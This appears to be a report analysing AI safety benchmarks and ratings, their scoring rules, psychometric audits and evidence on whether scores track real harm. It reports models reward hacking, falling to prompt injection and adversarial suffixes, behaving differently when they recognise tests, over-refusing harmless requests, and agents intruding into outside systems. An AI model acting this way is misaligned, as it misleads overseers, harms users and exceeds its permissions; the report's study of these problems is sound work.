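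Over-refusal also lowers the average only slightly. Suppose a model scores 0.97 on BBQ and refuses every request in the other four tests. It gets full marks on three of them and about 0.44 on XSTest, where 200 of the 450 prompts are unsafe. Its overall score is 0.88, higher than DeepSeek's or xAI's, even though it is useful only for multiple-choice questions.

Kaiyom and colleagues wrote that HELM Safety can't designate a model as safe, and that even the best models were very likely to behave unsafely at times. They also repeated HarmBench on nine models with an automated attack that adds a string of apparent nonsense to each request. Scores fell by 26% on average, and GPT-4 Turbo dropped from third to sixth, behind a small Llama model that it had easily outscored without the attack. A buyer who expects hostile users would therefore want a different ranking from one who doesn't.

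By version 1.17.0, HELM Safety's leaderboard covered 81 models. Two entries in a catalogue of benchmark data, Stanford AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests* and *Anthropic Red Team*, describe the tests as saturated, meaning that leading models score so close to the maximum that the tests can barely distinguish them. Keeping saturated tests in the average makes scores comparable over time, but also makes a serious weakness on another test look smaller.

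### A grade relative to other models

AILuminate comes from MLCommons, an engineering consortium whose members include companies that build AI. A 2024 trial version tested seven of 13 planned hazard categories, using about 43,000 prompts made from templates. MLCommons (2025) reports that by May 2025 the grades were based on 24,000 prompts in 12 categories, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, hate and self-harm. Developers didn't see the test prompts in advance and had no access to the AI evaluator that judged the responses, so they couldn't easily train a model to score well on the test.

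Under the scheme published with version 1.0 in December 2024, every grade except "excellent" depends on how a model's rate of unsafe responses compares with that of reference models. A model is "excellent" if fewer than 0.1% of its responses are unsafe. It is "very good" if its rate is less than half the reference rate, "good" if it is between half and one and a half times that rate, "fair" if it is up to three times, and "poor" if it is higher.

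If the reference models respond unsafely 2% of the time, a model that does so 1.1% of the time is graded good, and one at 0.9% is graded very good. If MLCommons replaced the reference models with safer ones that responded unsafely 1% of the time, both models would be graded good, although neither had changed. A relative grade helps a buyer who has to pick from the current market, but it is less useful to a hospital that needs to know whether any model is safe enough for its patients.

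AILuminate uses so many prompts that chance in their selection has little effect on the results. If a model fails 1% of 24,000 randomly chosen prompts, its true failure rate is within about 0.13 percentage points of that, whereas a single response changes a SimpleSafetyTests result by a whole percentage point. But more prompts can't correct a biased evaluator. If the evaluator misclassified 1% of safe responses as unsafe, a model that gave only safe responses would appear to fail ten times as often as the "excellent" grade allows.

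### Seven experts and nine companies

The Future of Life Institute grades companies instead of models. For the Summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, published in July, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June. The evidence included company documents, news reports, benchmark results and replies to a 35-question survey. Staff sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

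Seven outside experts then gave each company letter grades for the domains they knew about. They could weight the indicators within a domain as they saw fit. The institute turned the letters into numbers (4.0 for an A, 3.0 for a B and so on), averaged the experts' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain scores.

| Company | Score | Grade | Short of the next grade by | Returned the survey |
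|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | 0.04 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | 0.02 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | 0.29 | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | 0.38 | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | 0.12 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | 0.13 | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | 0.05 | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | 0.23 | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | 0.37 | No |

Averaging the domains lets strength in one make up for weakness in another. Anthropic got a B+ for information sharing and a D+ for existential safety (preparations for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities). If the lowest domain grade set the overall grade, as under Euro NCAP's worst score principle, Anthropic and OpenAI would both get a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six companies an F. That rule might be better for anyone who thinks existential safety matters most, but it would not distinguish between most of the companies.

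Weighting the domains equally also gives their indicators unequal weights. If a reviewer weights all indicators within a domain equally, each of the four existential safety indicators counts two and a half times as much as each of the ten information sharing indicators.

### How 0.03 points became a lower grade

OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ in the Winter 2025 edition to C in Summer 2026 because its score dropped from 2.31 to 2.28, and a C+ begins at 2.3. Google DeepMind's score fell by more than twice as much, from 2.08 to 2.01, but its grade stayed the same because the score remained above 2.0. Someone who reads only the letter grades would think that OpenAI had got worse and Google DeepMind had not.

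One reviewer's grade could have made the difference. If all seven reviewers graded a domain and one had given OpenAI a B instead of a C, the domain average would have risen by a seventh of a point and the overall score by a sixth of that, about 0.024, to roughly 2.30. Not every reviewer graded every domain, so a single grade often has a larger effect.

The fall might not reflect anything OpenAI did, either. Between the editions, the institute added two indicators to the current harms domain, one on serious incidents and one on military use, and an expert joined the panel. Either change could move a score by a few hundredths. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, which may help reviewers be candid, but outsiders can't work out how much the reviewers disagreed or whether 0.03 is within normal variation.

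The index rounds down, giving each company the highest grade whose threshold it has fully reached. If it used the nearest grade instead, six of the nine companies would move up. Anthropic would have a B−, OpenAI would still have its C+, and one company, Mistral, would fail instead of three. Both rules are defensible. The institute prints the score next to the letter, so careful readers can see how close a company was to the next grade. However, the patients in Pope's study followed the rank even when the magazine printed the score beside it.

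### Scores inside scores

The AI Safety Index uses HELM Safety as one of four sets of benchmark results in its current harms domain. A flaw in HarmBench would therefore affect the HELM Safety average, then the reviewers' view of current harms, and finally the company's overall grade.

The effect on the overall grade is probably small. If a reviewer weighted the domain's nine indicators equally, HELM Safety would make up 1/54 of the total, and HarmBench, one of the five older tests it combines, would make up 1/270. The domain grade is at greater risk, because reviewers may treat four sets of benchmark results as independent confirmation when the benchmarks share the same weaknesses. A reviewer who sees only the HELM Safety average also can't tell that xAI scored 0.40 on one of the five tests, though the institute's evidence sheet shows the separate results.

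Gaps in one score also carry over to scores built from it. In November 2025, HELM Safety had no results for the Z.ai and Alibaba models that the institute wanted to assess. Reviewers for the Winter 2025 edition judged those two companies on the remaining evidence, and both still received an overall grade, like the other six.

### What the panel could not see

The institute relies mostly on public information and assumes that companies' official reports are true. It acknowledges that this makes it hard to tell a company with poor safety practices from one that discloses little. For example, it can't assess how well companies protect their models from theft, because they rarely disclose this. It also describes benchmark performance as a floor, since the tests don't capture many harms, such as users' suicides or growing dependence on chatbots.

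Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't return the survey, and they hold the bottom four places. Companies with weak safety practices may have chosen not to answer. But not answering may also have lowered their grades, because it gave reviewers less evidence of what they do well and because returning the survey is itself one of the indicators of information sharing. Readers can't separate these explanations using the index, so it is safer to treat a low grade as a lack of evidence that a company is careful than as proof that it is careless.

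Another indicator records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the Future of Life Institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it can be done safely. A company could run careful tests and still disagree with the policy, so this indicator partly measures agreement with the issuer. It is only one of 37 indicators, but it gives companies an easy reason to dismiss the grade.

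Mistral, which came last, has objected that the framework doesn't suit open models. This is a fair objection to some indicators, such as whether a company prevents customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training. That is very hard to prevent once anyone can download the model. But the institute also criticised Mistral for lacking a published safety framework and a clear governance structure, which a developer of open models could provide. Mistral would probably still get a poor grade even with a generous adjustment for openness.

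### Seventeen tests and no total

Gray Swan launched its tracker with five existing tests and twelve new ones introduced with the chip maker Nvidia. According to Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, a Bulgarian news report, they cover cybersecurity, data protection, content safety, interaction between people and AI, and bias.

One test measures reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases across 25 scenarios. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

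A model that always cheated in just one of the 25 scenarios would have a cheating rate of 4%. The gap between OpenAI and Anthropic is smaller than that, so a single scenario could account for it, and a different set of scenarios might reverse their order. The gap between either of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash is much too large to explain this way.

Google's newest models did best on a different test, which measures resistance to prompt injection. In these attacks, someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, to make it act against its user's wishes. Attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon, compared with 64.7% against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A buyer who wants an AI agent to read strangers' emails might reasonably choose Gemini 4, but one who wants a cheaper Google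 model to run unsupervised coding tasks should worry about Gemini 3.8 Flash. A single grade for Google would hide this difference between its models.

Some of the companies Gray Swan tests are also its customers. Its *Latest News* describes its security platform as "used by Anthropic, OpenAI, and Meta". Gray Swan therefore has a reason to avoid embarrassing them, but also a reason to show that AI models are unsafe without its products. The bad result for Nvidia's model is mildly reassuring, because Nvidia helped introduce the new tests.

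On the same day, 1 December 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched an index that gives a single total score, which the tracker lacks. Its *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes how the index combines four public evaluations with one of the company's own. The index counts both the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless requests that it answers, with more weight on refusals.

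That weight can decide which model ranks higher. Suppose one model refuses 99% of harmful requests but answers only 60% of harmless ones, while another refuses 90% of harmful requests and answers 90% of harmless ones. With equal weights, the first scores 79.5 and the second scores 90. The first moves ahead once refusals make up more than about 77% of the score. This method still handles over-refusal better than HELM Safety does, because a model that refuses everything scores zero on harmless requests.

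Artificial Analysis starts with harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy, where the right answer depends more on judgement or context. This avoids many disputes about the score, but a high "Safety Index" gives no information about several risks that an employer or a bank would care about. The company tests open-weight models on its own computers without extra safety filters, and commercial models through their developers' services. This is a sensible way to see what a determined attacker could do, but the score will be too pessimistic for a firm that plans to put its own filter in front of an open model.

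### Whether the scorers agree

If these scores measured the same property well, they should rank companies similarly. Their rankings are most alike at the top, where Anthropic and OpenAI lead the AI Safety Index, HELM Safety and the reward-hacking results, though not always in that order.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) reports results for HELM AIR, a separate Stanford test based on risks named in company policies and government regulations. The six companies in the HELM Safety table rank in almost the same order on HELM AIR, but the two tests' scores agree much less. On HELM AIR, OpenAI scores 0.93, Google DeepMind 0.74 and xAI 0.40. If a rule required a score of 0.8, all six companies would pass on HELM Safety but only OpenAI and Anthropic would pass on HELM AIR, so a regulator couldn't replace one test with the other and keep the same cut-off.

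Alibaba's results are harder to reconcile. Its model scored 0.79 on HELM AIR, third best of eight and ahead of Google DeepMind's, but the company ranks sixth of nine in the AI Safety Index. The dates and models differ, but the more important reason is probably that HELM AIR tests how a model responds, while most of the Index concerns how a company runs itself and what it publishes. Alibaba's model may refuse harmful requests quite well even though the company has not published a safety framework.

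SaferAI, a nonprofit, rates only AI companies' published safety frameworks. In July 2025, *Time* magazine reported its scores as 35% for Anthropic, 33% for OpenAI, 22% for Meta, 20% for Google DeepMind and 18% for xAI. The AI Safety Index of the same month had the same two leaders but placed Meta behind both Google DeepMind and xAI. SaferAI has since updated its ratings. In Summer 2026, the Index's reviewers gave Google DeepMind a C for its safety framework and Meta a C−, the reverse of their order in SaferAI's earlier ratings, though the frameworks had changed since then.

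Agreement between SaferAI and the Index would be weak evidence. The institute uses SaferAI's indicators for its safety frameworks domain, and SaferAI supplied some of the evidence, although the institute's own panel assigns the grades. The two scores launched in December 2026 also share origins. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) reports that Nvidia and Microsoft wrote the list of risks behind the Artificial Analysis index. Gray Swan supported that work, and its tracker covers the same five areas.

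Nvidia released the list in a package with tests and tools for training models to do better on those tests. This helps developers fix problems the tests reveal, but it also makes it easier to raise a score without improving safety in situations the list omits. Another score built on the same list might not show that lack of improvement.

### Features that help them spread

The table compares the four scores on the nine adoption features.

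| Adoption feature | HELM Safety | AILuminate | AI Safety Index | Gray Swan's tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordered scale | 0 to 1 | Five grades | A number and a letter | Separate rates for 17 tests |
| Comparison across suppliers | Yes, by model | Yes, by model | Yes, by company | Yes, by model |
| Low cost | Free to read | Free to read | Free to read | Free to read |
| No need for the supplier's cooperation | Needs only access to the model | Needs only access to the model | Can grade silent companies, on less evidence | Needs only access to the model |
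| An issuer that looks independent | A university | Partly, as an industry consortium | An outside panel, but an issuer that campaigns | Partly, as it sells to developers |
| A cut-off that fits a rule | Any decimal | The grade | The grade | Any percentage on a chosen test |
| A record that defends the decision | Public scores and responses | A published grade | Grades and the evidence behind them | Public results and a log of changes |
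| Use by others already | An input to the AI Safety Index | Partners in Singapore and India | Press coverage | Press coverage since its launch |
| A name that survives changes of method | Yes, through many versions | Since version 1.0 | Yes, through four editions | Too new to tell |

All four are free, so cost can't explain why one would spread further than another. AILuminate's grades are probably the easiest to put in a contract, because "at least very good" needs no explanation and the buyer doesn't have to choose a number. The AI Safety Index is the easiest to put in a headline, since people already know what a C means and recognise the companies. But because it grades companies, it is less useful to a purchasing manager choosing between two models from the same company.

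Gray Swan's tracker lacks an ordered scale, the feature with the best evidence behind it, but reporters quickly supplied one. Gray Swan publishes no total score, so it did not have to choose weights for its 17 tests. In a headline, Fakti used the results of just one test, on reward hacking, to tell readers which models were the "most honest", although honesty covers much more than not cheating on a task.

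## Whether AI safety benchmarks measure safety

Fakti called some models the "most honest", which assumes that one trait, honesty, explains the test results and that the models also show this trait outside the test. Anyone who reads a benchmark score as a measure of safety makes the same two assumptions about safety. In 2026, two teams checked the first assumption with statistical methods from educational testing and found that it largely failed. There is much less evidence on the second.

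### How item response theory works

A raw benchmark score counts the items a model passed, so an item that every model passes counts as much as one that separates careful models from careless ones. Item response theory (IRT) instead uses the whole pattern of passes and failures to estimate each model's ability, along with the difficulty and discrimination of each item. Discrimination is how sharply an item separates models of different ability. In the two-parameter version, the probability that a model passes an item is:

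P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. In a safety test, "ability" may simply mean a tendency to refuse harmful requests. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing. The table applies the formula to three invented items.

| Item | Model with ability 0 | Model with ability 1 | Model with ability 2 |
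|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty 1, discrimination 2 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| Difficulty 1, discrimination 0.5 | 38% | 50% | 62% |
| Difficulty −3, discrimination 2 | 99.8% | 99.97% | Over 99.99% |

The information an item gives about a model is a² × P × (1 − P), where P is the model's chance of passing. For the model with ability 1, that is 1 for the top item and only 0.0013 for the bottom one, so a tester would need about 750 items as easy as the bottom one to learn as much as from a single item like the top one. A saturated test, which nearly every model passes, therefore gives little information about which model is safer.

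IRT can also show whether a single tendency is enough to explain the results. If the same models refuse both to write malware and to give poison recipes, a single tendency to refuse may explain both. If many models refuse one but not the other, and differences in difficulty can't explain why, a total score mixes at least two tendencies.

### Eight benchmarks and at least two abilities

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested 192 models on 5,255 items from eight safety benchmarks. Two of the four researchers are independent, and two work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The GRE and GMAT, two admission tests for graduate study, rely on the same kind of statistics, according to a blog post with the same title as the paper.

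The researchers first estimated each model's ability on each benchmark separately. They then looked for the fewest underlying factors that could reproduce the correlations between the eight abilities, using the 134 models with a valid score on every item. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

The three factors are labelled refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench both test whether a model refuses harmful requests. They belong to the refusal strictness factor and rank models similarly, with a correlation of 0.89, so a suite that includes both counts nearly the same behaviour twice. Truthfulness is almost unrelated to refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.01.

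The name "contextual harm" is less convincing. Of the factor's two benchmarks, AdvBench consists of harmful requests, like HarmBench, and the other concerns health. They are also the only two of the eight benchmarks scored by a program that searches answers for set phrases, so the factor could partly reflect the scoring method. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the names as summaries rather than validated constructs. Some of their statistical criteria indicate two factors and others three, and they consider only "at least two" robust.

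The sample is large for AI research but small for this kind of statistical analysis, and each model answered each item only once. OpenAI's entries are mostly small or older models, so the results may not hold for the most capable ones. Still, 47% is far too low to treat the eight benchmarks as interchangeable measures of a single property called safety.

### Why refusing too much raises a harm score

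Scores on both HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate negatively (between −0.77 and −0.67) with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which gives models credit for answering harmless requests that look harmful. Models that do well on the harm tests therefore tend to refuse more of these harmless requests.

A model can raise its harm score by getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or by refusing more requests of every kind. In a simplified example, a model gives each request a suspicion score and refuses any request above a cut-off. The scores for harmful and harmless requests are normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1, but harmful requests score two points higher on average. For the third model in the table, which tells them apart better, the averages are three points apart.

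| Invented model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Average of harmful refused and harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off halfway between the averages | 84% | 16% | 84% |
| Same model, cut-off one point lower | 98% | 50% | 74% |
| Better at telling requests apart, cut-off halfway | 93% | 7% | 93% |

A harm benchmark would rank the model with the lower cut-off first, even though that model refuses half of all harmless requests and is no better at recognising danger. The third model shows that a developer can avoid the trade-off and improve both results by making a model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The negative correlation shows only that strictness explained much of the difference between the models in this sample.

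Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that averaging harm tests with over-refusal tests cancels out part of what they measure. When they reversed the over-refusal score before averaging the three refusal tests, 25 well-chosen items reproduced the full ranking with a correlation of 0.96 instead of 0.79. But the reversed average measures strictness, so a model could come first by refusing harmless requests. In the invented example, the ordinary average puts the best model first. A buyer may well prefer an average of opposing tests to a score that a few items can reproduce more accurately, provided that the maker of the average can justify the weights.

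### What HELM Safety's average is made of

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) applied similar statistics to HELM Safety, the Stanford average of five tests, to find out whether a single tendency to refuse harmful requests explains the scores of 81 models. The researchers came from Carnegie Mellon, Indiana University and Google, which also funded the work.

Only HarmBench, with a pass rate of 0.67, still separated the models well enough for a proper examination. SimpleSafetyTests, AnthropicRedTeam and the harmful part of XSTest had average pass rates of 0.92 to 0.94, which left too little variation between models. Most of what a buyer can currently learn about refusals from HELM Safety therefore depends on HarmBench.

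Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the HarmBench results, fitted statistical models to the rest and used them to predict the hidden results. They measured the error with log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual result. Lower is better, and giving every result a probability of 0.5 would score 0.693. The last column of the table converts the log-loss back into a typical probability, the geometric mean of p.

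| Statistical model | Log-loss | Typical probability given to the true result |
|---|---|---|
| One ability, most accurate version | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three abilities, for direct, contextual and copyright requests | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven abilities, one for each subject | 0.255 | 77% |

The three-ability model predicted better in all five random splits of the data. Copyright requests, which ask a model to reproduce protected text, stood out the most. A model's ability to recite a song probably depends largely on what it memorised in training, which has little to do with whether it would refuse to help make a bomb.

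A single overall score can mislead a buyer. A HarmBench test might have 300 direct and contextual requests and 100 copyright requests. A model that passes 90% of the first group and 10% of the copyright requests would score 70%, the same as a model that passes 70% of each. The first model is much safer for a buyer worried about weapons, and the second is safer for a publisher worried about lawsuits.

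The evidence against a single ability is much weaker without the copyright items. A model with two abilities still predicted better than a model with one in every division of the data, but the log-loss was 0.278 against 0.293, which means the models typically assigned probabilities of about 76% and 75% to the observed outcomes. Abilities on direct and contextual requests also correlated at 0.785. A HarmBench score that left out copyright might therefore come fairly close to measuring one tendency to refuse, even though it would fail a strict statistical test for a single ability.

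Stewart and colleagues also compared OpenAI's 21 models with Anthropic's 11. If one ability explained the scores, two models with the same ability should be equally likely to pass any given item, whoever built them. On 13 of the 398 items, however, the two developers' models had different chances of passing even at the same ability. When the researchers matched models separately on direct, contextual and copyright requests, only one item still showed a difference. Most of the differences may therefore have come from combining unlike items into one score, but the researchers caution that the separate matching could also hide real differences between developers.

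Their results apply to one version of one leaderboard. None of the 81 models dates from 2026, and models from the same developer are too similar to count as independent observations. The researchers counted an answer as a pass only if both AI judges gave it full marks, and they didn't repeat the analysis with HarmBench's original scoring method.

### Whether a mixed score can still rank models

Stewart and colleagues concede that a score built from separate behaviours can still rank overall safety, and that this is enough for some purposes. But the score can't show that the higher-ranked model is safer in any particular respect.

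Car safety suggests that a combined score can be useful without measuring a single trait. Cars that did better on Kahane's combined score for three different kinds of injury, to the head, chest and legs, had fewer deaths in real head-on collisions. Nobody had to show that one property, "crash protection", caused all the dummy readings. A combined AI score could be useful in the same way if its makers weighted each behaviour by the harm it causes and then checked the total against real harm. The two psychometric audits show that HELM Safety's makers can't defend its average as a measure of one trait, but neither audit had the records of harm needed to test whether the average picks out safer models.

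### Safety scores that tracked capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether some safety benchmarks measure safety at all. They combined each model's results on general tests, such as mathematics and medical questions, into one capability score, then calculated how closely that score correlated with results on safety benchmarks. Most of the comparisons used 26 chat models.

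| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| HarmBench with three jailbreak methods | Refusing harmful requests despite tricks | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Sycophancy test | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |

For comparison, the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests, correlate at about 0.82. About half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked capability. A developer could therefore raise its score on them by training a bigger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues called safetywashing. They cited Google DeepMind, which presented results on the easier version of BBQ, the bias test, as a safety measure. In that version the text contains the answer, and it serves mainly as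 a comparison for the version in which the text doesn't. Results on the easier version correlated at 0.77 with capability.

A test whose scores correlate highly with capability can still be useful. More capable models may repeat fewer falsehoods, and users benefit whatever the reason. But such a test gives little evidence of whether a developer took more care than its rivals. The negative correlations show that more capable models did worse on some tests, agreeing with users too readily and knowing more that could help someone build a weapon. Several of the researchers had helped create HarmBench, which did well in the comparison, though anyone could repeat the calculation.

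HarmBench was not among the benchmarks criticized for measuring capability, but in the 2026 audits, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that it largely measures strictness, and Stewart and colleagues found that it mixes in copyright. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also found that TruthfulQA shares a factor with Do-Not-Answer, a test of refusing harmful requests, but that models that did well on TruthfulQA tended to do worse on AHB, another such test (a correlation of −0.56). If TruthfulQA and AHB scores are averaged, a gain in knowledge could therefore offset a loss of caution. Neither audit measured general capability, so the 2024 correlations may no longer hold for current models.

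### What most benchmarks leave out

The faults extend beyond the best-known tests. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only known risks that researchers had defined in advance. Sixty-eight per cent used single exchanges, although people often have long conversations with chatbots or let them act as agents.

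Testing for known risks is sensible, as crash tests do. The greater problem is how benchmarks add up the results. Of the 210 benchmarks in the review, 79% relied on the share of answers that passed or failed, which ignores how severe each failure is. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels.

A failure rate also doesn't measure how often a system gives harmful answers in use, because that depends on how often users make harmful requests. Suppose two chatbots each fail on 2% of harmful requests. If one request in 1,000 is harmful on the first service and one in 10,000 on the second, the first gives 20 harmful answers per million requests and the second gives two. Yu and colleagues calculated that systems with similar scores could differ tenfold in risk once in use. They also examined AIR 2024, the benchmark behind Stanford's HELM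 AIR scores, and praised its basis in regulations and company policies but criticised it for reporting refusal rates without a margin of error.

Benchmarks also use the same metric name for different things. In *AISafetyBenchExplorer*, Solanke (2026) catalogued 195 safety benchmarks and found that "safety score" meant keeping forbidden information secret in one, an equally weighted measure of personalised safety in another and a weighted measure of medical safety in a third. A buyer can't tell which model is safer by comparing 85 on one with 90 on another. Solanke also classed 137 of the benchmarks' code repositories as stale and found that 165 of the benchmarks tested only English. His catalogue is a single-author preprint, and he didn't systematically count how often names clash. Both reviews support the earlier finding by Bean and colleagues that definitions are often contested, but all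 three probably cover many of the same benchmarks.

### When models notice the test

Even a well-built benchmark can mislead if a model behaves differently because it recognises the test. In early December 2026, OpenAI said that its models were getting better at recognising tests with each generation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). More capable models notice artificial data or inconsistent tool responses more easily. A test that seemed realistic to one generation may seem obviously fake to the next, so its scores may not be comparable over time even if the questions stay the same.

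Other developers face the same problem. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level within months. According to OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

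*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study from OpenAI, compared six models' behaviour in a safety test with their behaviour in similar real situations. The test checked whether agents respect warnings they come across during a task. All six models did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points according to Infobae. This is the opposite of the obvious worry that models behave well only while someone is testing them.

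A model's guess about the test's purpose seems to have mattered more than whether it noticed it was being tested. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61% of the time. When it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions, which would make ignoring the warning seem right, it succeeded 23% of the time. Hsu and Arnesen then ran an experiment in which telling models only that they were being tested made no significant difference, but telling them the right purpose and telling them the wrong one moved the results substantially in opposite directions.

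This favours OpenAI, which has an interest in showing that its models are safer than their scores. The comparison covers only one company's models, and the test situations only approximately matched real ones. A small experiment on another company's models suggests that tests can also make a model look safer than it is. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that when a task included a line saying it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of the earlier Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If both results are right, a buyer can't correct for test awareness by adjusting scores by a fixed amount, because even the direction of the error depends on the model and the test.

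IRT can detect some of this. A model that fails easy items while passing hard ones is suspicious even if its total score looks normal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to be as cautious as possible during a test. When a model was cautious only on certain items, the method detected it at least 90% of the time, but also wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary models. When a model was cautious throughout, the method detected it only 35% of the time, because it looked like a stricter model. Comparing its results with earlier ones raised detection to over 90%. But these models were following simple instructions, and the researchers don't claim they could catch a model trained to evade the check.

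OpenAI's answer is to combine fixed tests with monitoring of real use and AI agents that search for bad behaviour. The Ukrainian news report *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (РБК-Украина) notes that the agents' findings don't show how often a problem occurs in practice. Only monitoring can show this, and outsiders rarely see its results.

### Checking the AI Safety Index against later incidents

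The best evidence that any of these scores measures safety would be that models or companies with better scores later cause less harm. The AI Safety Index allows a rough check, because the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its Summer 2026 edition on 3 June and several serious incidents became public afterwards.

Taken at face value, later incident reports suggest that the Index ranked the companies backwards. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta took the top four places, and the reports described AI agents from the same four companies entering outside systems. If incidents had occurred at four of the nine companies at random, the chance that those four would be exactly the top four was one in 126.

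There are good reasons not to take the comparison at face value. Part of it isn't a prediction, since Anthropic said in July that its models' breaches of three organisations dated back to April. The panel can't have taken the breaches into account, because nobody had disclosed them yet.

Companies also differ in how many chances their agents have to break into something. A company that runs more agents on harder tasks creates more of these chances, and a more capable agent may succeed where a less capable one fails. Some of the intrusions happened during tests of hacking ability, which a careless company might not run at all. Companies differ in disclosure too, because the public usually learns of an intrusion only if the company or its victim detects and reports it. The table compares two invented companies.

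| | Careful company | Careless company |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusions per million hours of agent work | 2 | 10 |
| Hours of agent work | 2,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Expected intrusions | 4 | 1 |
| Share that becomes public | 75% | 20% |
| Expected public intrusions | 3 | 0.2 |

The careless company is five times as dangerous per hour, but there is about an 82% chance that the public hears of no intrusion by its agents. The news would probably report intrusions by the careful company's agents several times. The Index worsens this distortion by giving companies credit for sharing information. Companies that disclose more should therefore tend to have both higher grades and more known incidents, even if their agents are no more dangerous.

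None of this shows that the Index works. If the incidents had happened at the four lowest-ranked companies instead, its supporters might have claimed a success, and the same objections would have applied. A fair test would compare the number of intrusions per hour of agent work at all nine companies, adjusted for severity and counted by the same outside investigators. Kahane could test crash ratings because official records include deaths in head-on collisions whether or not the carmaker wants them known. Researchers studying intrusions by AI agents still depend largely on what companies choose to reveal.

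## Who relies on AI safety scores

By December 2026, journalists and policy writers often cited AI safety scores, but there was little public evidence that buyers used them to choose between products. The best-known AI laws and the US government's purchasing rules called for tests and documents rather than a minimum safety score. The numbers with legal force measured how much computing went into a model, which is a rough indication of its power but not of how carefully the developer built it.

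### Buyers ask for documents

The AI Safety Index shows that people can cite a score without using it. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) told business readers that the index was more useful for judging a vendor's governance than for ranking products. But the article advised purchasing teams to request current evaluation results, independent tests and incident-response procedures, then decide whether the model's controls suited the planned work. It didn't suggest a minimum grade or name a buyer that had set one.

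The US federal government publishes its purchasing rules, so its demands are easier to check than a private firm's. In December 2025 the White House budget office issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). Under it, agencies must ask anyone selling them a language model for an acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way to report bad outputs, and a model, system or data card. The cards are developers' summaries of how they built and tested a model, and they often include benchmark scores. Agencies may also ask for scores on bias, helpfulness, honesty or accuracy.

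The memo names no benchmark and sets no pass mark. A vendor has to answer the request for a card, but any scores on it come from tests the developer chose to run. Those scores may also have little to do with safety in the usual sense, because the memo implements an executive order on truthfulness and political neutrality. The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026) made the memo's approach mandatory across that department in May, so the department must ask for the documents.

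Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objected that the memo lets vendors evaluate their own products, often on benchmarks the AI industry developed. All of the more than 20 public purchasing professionals Hickok had interviewed wanted robust, independent evaluations. The sample is small, and Hickok's organisation campaigns for stricter rules. Still, these buyers wanted someone trustworthy to test the product, and a common grade wouldn't necessarily ensure that.

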